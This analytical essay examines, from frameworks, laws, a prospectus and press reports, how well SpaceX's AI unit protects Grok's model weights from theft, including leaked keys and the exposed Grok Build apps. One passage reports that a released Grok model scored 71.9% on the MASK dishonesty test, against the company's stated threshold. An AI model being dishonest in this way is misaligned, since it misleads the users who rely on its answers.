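Private lawsuits do little to deter governments from stealing weights. Feith explains in *The First “State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft”* that China's government has sovereign immunity in American courts, so private victims generally can't sue it there, and proposes that Congress change the law. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority in AI security. Such a strategy would depend on what governments can threaten each other with, and a developer can't add to those threats by suing its former employees.

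## Judging SpaceX's AI unit on the public record

Outsiders can't see how SpaceX's AI unit guards Grok's weights, so they have to rely on its published safety frameworks, legally required disclosures, SpaceX's share prospectus and press reports of several data leaks. These sources show fairly well what the company has promised but contain little evidence about whether it has kept those promises.

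### Three versions of a promise

The company has published three frameworks in xAI's name that cover the theft of its models. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on 30 December, and a new version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. All three are mostly about other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and each has a paragraph or two on security.

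| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | A "motivated non-state actor" | The same | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors |
| Promise | Security sufficient to prevent theft | The same | "Appropriate" standards, and a written goal reviewed every year |
| Measures for the weights | None | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring of transfers | The same three |
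| What an outsider could check | Nothing | Almost nothing | Whether an outside evaluation exists and what it covers |

In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was "sufficient to prevent" the theft of its "critical model information" by a motivated non-state actor. Non-state actors include criminal gangs, industrial spies and resentful employees. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop them, so xAI was in effect claiming roughly SL3 or better.

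Critics found this implausible, mainly because xAI gave no reason to believe it. The company could have let an auditor inspect its systems and comment publicly, or published redacted results of a test break-in. Critics also argued that an outside group can recruit an employee, so a company that can't stop its own insiders can't stop every motivated non-state actor.

The timing was also awkward because, by xAI's own account in *xAI v. Li*, it had discovered nine days earlier that an engineer had copied confidential files to personal storage. xAI could reply that "critical model information" meant only the weights, which it hasn't clearly accused Li of taking, but it never defined the phrase.

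Readers could check one promise in the August framework, though it didn't concern theft. xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% according to xAI's own documentation. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model was for programming. That may be right, but the framework contained no exception for programming models. The episode is a reason to be cautious about xAI's promises that outsiders can't check.

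The December version repeated the claim about non-state actors and named three measures for the first time: encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring. They are sensible but vague. Encryption helps against insiders only if few of them can use the keys, and xAI didn't say who holds the keys. Role-based access ties permissions to a person's job, which could still let hundreds of people read the weights. Real-time monitoring would be a clear improvement on the summer of 2025, when xAI took 17 days to notice the copying it alleges. xAI also assigned periodic audits to its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks. The audits are internal, and the company hasn't published any results.

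The June 2026 version makes a weaker promise, even though it adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers. xAI undertakes to keep a document, called the Security Goal, that identifies the attackers its measures are designed to stop, but it no longer claims that the measures are sufficient to stop any of them.

Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the company also doesn't explain which insiders it means. xAI's "insider threats" might cover an engineer who works on the weights every day, or only staff who would have to break into the systems that hold them.

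### The two outside standards

In the June version, xAI says it based its security standards on NIST 800-171, a list of requirements from the US government's standards institute for companies that hold sensitive federal information. The current revision contains 97 requirements. Several would help against insiders, including requirements to screen staff, give people only the access their jobs need and remove that access when they leave. But xAI could base its standards on the list without meeting all 97 requirements. NIST also didn't write the list for terabyte-sized files that many machines have to load.

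SpaceX should know these requirements well, because it is a defence contractor and about a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies. But they apply to systems that hold government information, so SpaceX could follow them carefully there and use looser rules for the machines that train Grok.

xAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually of several months. This is independent scrutiny, but the company chooses which systems the evaluation covers, and companies normally show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. An evaluation of the systems that store users' conversations might not touch the weights at all. A large customer of Grok could ask for the report and read the description of its scope, which would be more informative than anything in the three frameworks.

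### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on xAI's December framework. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

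The Act doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately, and the Act lets companies leave out details that would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets. The three measures in the December framework may well satisfy the Act.

The Act probably does more to discourage exaggeration. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That may help explain why xAI had dropped the claim about non-state actors by June. If so, the weaker wording is more honest and doesn't mean that security got worse.

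### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific about weights. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. In July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The term "Security Goal" comes from that chapter, which requires the goal to cover threats from insiders.

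Under the code, developers should also keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, and prevent people from copying them to devices the company doesn't manage. They should encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate. People who could get access to the weights need background checks. A developer can use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

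If xAI does all of this, its defences are considerably better than its framework shows. The European Commission's AI Office is better placed to find out, because signatories must give it their full frameworks, while the public may see only a summary. Using the code's vocabulary is weak evidence by itself, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the same chapter, offers sample wording that any company may copy.

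The code's security commitment also has a large exception for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Whether the commitment covers a version of Grok could therefore depend on how that version compares with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A comparison of overall capability could exempt a Grok model that was weaker in general but better at something dangerous.

### Whether the public would hear of a theft

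These rules don't guarantee that a theft of Grok's weights would become public. The California Act requires the developer to report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The European code requires an initial report within five days of discovering a serious breach such as the theft of weights, but the report goes to officials.

As a listed company, SpaceX also has duties to investors. SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. But SpaceX earns money from rockets, satellite internet and renting out computing power, so it might decide that losing one version of Grok wasn't material. None of these duties helps if the company never notices the theft.

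### The warnings to investors

SpaceX discussed the theft of its AI technology in its preliminary prospectus of 1 June 2026. It listed model weights and source code among the valuable property that its AI work puts at risk. It named insiders among the possible attackers and warned that competitors might learn its trade secrets through misappropriation "including by employees". It also said that rivals might copy its technology through distillation, and that it might not have confidentiality agreements with everyone who needed to sign one.

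Most of this is weak evidence about SpaceX's security. Lawyers write these warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so they include almost everything that could go wrong. A company with excellent security would probably publish a similar list.

The passage on the AI business is more specific. After buying xAI in February, SpaceX had to introduce management structures, controls and procedures suited to a larger organisation, and many of these steps were "not yet complete" in June. SpaceX didn't mention weight security in this passage, and some of the unfinished controls may have been purely financial. But it also described reorganisations and personnel changes, and warned of departures and leadership turnover. Each time someone leaves, the company could fail to revoke an old access key or notice a suspicious download.

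The prospectus also discloses that the AI business rents some of its computing power from outside cloud companies. If Grok's weights are on those machines, SpaceX has the same problem there that its tenants have at Colossus.

In its prospectus, SpaceX described the compromise of its weights only as a risk. Companies can get into trouble for presenting a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 the publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had described a data breach as hypothetical after one had happened. The prospectus is therefore slight evidence that SpaceX knew of no major theft of its weights by June 2026.

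### The Grok weights anyone can download

The company has published some of Grok's weights, so those are no longer secret. In March 2024 xAI released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, through a torrent and under a licence that allows almost any use. In August 2025 it put Grok 2.5 on Hugging Face, in files totalling about 500 gigabytes. Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

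These were deliberate releases, so they don't count against the company's security. But an assessor who sees a report of "leaked Grok weights" should first check which version is involved, because xAI may have published it. The releases could also slightly help a thief who stole a newer model, since anyone can study the published models, and what they learn would be useful for running a successor with a similar design.

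### Leaked keys and public conversations

The company's known accidents have exposed things other than model weights. In spring 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published an access key on GitHub. The key worked for at least 60 models, including unreleased versions of Grok and models adapted to internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such mistakes, had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

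In July 2025 Krebs reported a similar leak by Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Elez had published a script containing a key to about 50 xAI models. Anyone who found either key could query the models and perhaps draw out internal information. Nothing in the reports suggested that the keys gave access to the stored weights.

On 20 August 2025, the date of the first framework, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Users had pressed a "share" button that created a public web page, and many apparently didn't realise that strangers could find the page through a search. The indexing exposed personal information but no part of the model.

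Two matters in 2026 also concerned customers' data. One, in July, was that Grok Build, the unit's AI programming tool, had uploaded users' code. The other, in October, was an inquiry into customer data by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools and had formed a partnership with SpaceX. Both raise questions about how companies handle customers' data, but neither is evidence that Grok's weights got out.

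### Claroc's study of Grok Build

The best-documented incident also involved Grok Build, which can publish a finished web app straight from a chat. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the security company Claroc published a study of these apps on its blog on 10 November 2026. *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026), written for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, gives a detailed press account.

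Grok Build gave each app a web address that began with a random combination of words, which a stranger would be very unlikely to guess. When somebody opens a web address, though, their computer uses the domain name system, the internet's directory, to find which server to contact. Some directory services record these lookups and make them searchable. 24 Канал's *Вразливість Grok Build призвела до витоку внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian broadcaster, explains that the random words came before the domain name instead of after it. The recorded lookups therefore included the random words, and Claroc could collect the addresses in bulk without guessing them.

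Claroc tested 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 apps still online. Of these, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Claroc screened the apps with an AI model, had people check a sample, and estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data, about 2% of the open apps.

The 94.7% figure is easy to misread. Many of the apps were games, calculators and other things their makers may have been happy for anyone to use. The sample also came from records of addresses somebody had opened, so it probably included too few of the apps people kept to themselves. The estimate of 650 to 800 is a better measure of harm, though it depends on how well the screening worked.

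Some of the private data was very sensitive. One app contained an intensive-care patient's test results. Another, made for a contractor, had the passwords of 18 accounts written into its code. A scorecard from a Tesla service centre listed 22 technicians with their efficiency and bonuses.

Employees of SpaceXSI and X, Musk's social network, had made 24 of the open apps. According to 24 Канал, the exposed material included an onboarding plan for new staff, a sales map with 594 strategic customers and an internal document on brand safety at X. The headline of Dent (2026), *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, is accurate, but the press accounts of that data don't mention any weights, and an app for sharing sales plans would be an unlikely place to keep them.

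### The company's reply

Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reported that SpaceXSI disputed Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process. SpaceXSI said that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them, and that publishing takes several steps. It also said that its employees' accounts default to "only you", so employees have to change the setting to make an app public.

Claroc answered that in the paid account it used for testing, the publishing panel had "anyone with the link" already selected. Both accounts could be true, since an app can be private until its maker publishes it and the publishing panel can still default to the widest audience. Claroc found that addresses of ChatGPT apps could appear in the same databases, but ChatGPT's sharing panel defaulted to "only me", so a stranger who found an address couldn't open the app.

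The company's defence of its product makes its own staff look worse. If employees' accounts do default to "only you", then the people who made the 24 internal apps, or someone acting for them, must have changed that setting. They may have wanted to share an app with colleagues and assumed nobody else would find the link.

Grok Build did have working protection. When Claroc chose "only you", strangers could reach neither the page nor the data behind it, and unpublishing an app took it offline within seconds. The code Grok wrote was less reliable. Claroc had it build a customer database of invented data for a sales team of four. The app added each new visitor to the team before checking whether that person was a member, so someone using an uninvited Google account could see all the records, change one and delete another.

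Reports differ on why the company acted. 24 Канал reported that the company didn't respond to Claroc until the researchers mentioned Musk in a post on X. The links began to disappear within hours of an email from the news site Ars Technica, according to henry. The company took down its own 24 apps, but many apps belonging to other users were still open when the articles appeared.

### What these incidents suggest about weight security

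Across the incidents, staff treated a link or a key as private when it wasn't, and the company was slow to act on outside warnings. It took about two months to deal with the first leaked key. In *Grok-Apps offen*, Januschewsky (2026) sees a longer pattern in Musk's AI projects of publishing first and thinking about the consequences only when they become publicly painful.

Habits like these could expose model weights. An engineer who leaves a key in a public script might do the same with a key to the system that stores the weights. A company that reacts slowly to a stranger's warning about a customer's app might also react slowly to a warning about a misplaced checkpoint. RAND's lower security levels depend heavily on routine care.

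But the incidents don't show how well the company protects its weights. The people who choose the default settings for a web app probably don't run the storage that holds the weights, and a company can be careless with sales documents but strict about its most valuable files. A developer could also have a spotless record on customer data and still let hundreds of engineers copy its models.

Other developers have had embarrassing leaks too, including Anthropic, which exposed Claude Code's source code. Researchers and journalists may also look harder at Musk's companies than at less famous ones, which would make the unit's record look worse by comparison.

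A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose 80% of developers with poor weight security would have a record like this, as would 50% of those with good weight security. Someone who initially thought poor and good security equally likely should then put the chance of poor security at about 62%. That is a reason to ask questions, but it falls far short of showing that Grok's weights are badly protected.

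### Safeguards documented, claimed and unknown

In the table below, "documented" means court papers describe the safeguard in use. Court papers are better evidence than a company's website because a party that misleads a court risks penalties, although the papers in *xAI v. Li* give xAI's side. "Claimed" means the company has said it has the safeguard but outsiders can't check the claim. "Unknown" means the company doesn't appear to have made a specific public statement about the safeguard.

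| Safeguard | Status | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | Documented | Li's agreement, though SpaceX warns that some people may not have signed one |
| Logs that can reveal copying | Documented for company files in 2025 | Software recorded the alleged upload, but xAI found it 17 days later |
| Encrypted weights | Claimed | Nothing about who holds the keys |
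| Role-based access | Claimed | Nothing about how many people can read the weights |
| Real-time monitoring of transfers | Claimed | Nothing about whether it blocks a transfer or only raises an alarm |
| Security Goal that covers insiders | Claimed | The document itself isn't public |
| Outside evaluation (SOC 2 Type II) | Claimed | Nothing about whether it covers the weights |
| Register of every copy | Unknown | The European code calls for one |
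| Two-person approval for copying | Unknown | No mention in the frameworks |
| Egress limits | Unknown | No figure for how much data can leave |
| Blocked USB ports | Unknown | No mention in the frameworks |
| Staff vetting | Unknown | An undefined reference to "personnel safeguards" for user data |
| Confidential computing | Unknown | No mention in the frameworks |
| Separation from tenants at Colossus 2 | Unknown | No published terms |

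The company may have many of the safeguards marked "unknown" and prefer not to describe them to potential thieves. But the unknown rows include most of the controls that would stop an engineer who already has access, so the public knows least about the safeguards against the people who could most easily copy the weights.

### What an independent audit would add

An audit could move many of these rows out of "claimed" and "unknown" without publishing anything useful to a thief. The auditor would need access to every system that holds the weights, including rented ones, and would have to test the safeguards instead of just reading the policies.

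The auditor could run some simple tests, such as checking the company's lists of copies and of people with access against the systems themselves. To test the monitoring, the auditor could use an ordinary engineer's account to copy a harmless file, matching the weights in size and format, to an unapproved place, then time how long the company takes to respond.

An auditor can sample past uses of the weights if there are too many to check in full. If 59 uses picked at random all had proper approval, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all uses lacked it. But a thief needs only one unapproved copy, so the auditor should also check the riskiest cases, such as emergency access, administrators' accounts and people who recently left.

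The company could then publish a short summary giving the auditor's name, the date, the systems covered, the kinds of insider considered and any serious failures remaining. The kinds of insider matter most, because a good result that left out engineers with access would repeat the gap in Anthropic's 2025 standard. A statement that at most 50 people could read the weights, and none could copy them without help, would be more informative than all three frameworks.

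Audits have limits. The company normally pays the auditor, who may soften the findings in the hope of more work. Auditors become insiders during the audit, so they need the same vetting and restrictions as staff. A good result covers only the period examined, and a reorganisation or a new data centre could make it out of date within months. An audit can't prove that nobody copied the weights earlier, especially if the old logs are incomplete. A team of accountants and hired hackers also can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. An audit could, however, establish whether one ordinary engineer could steal Grok's weights.
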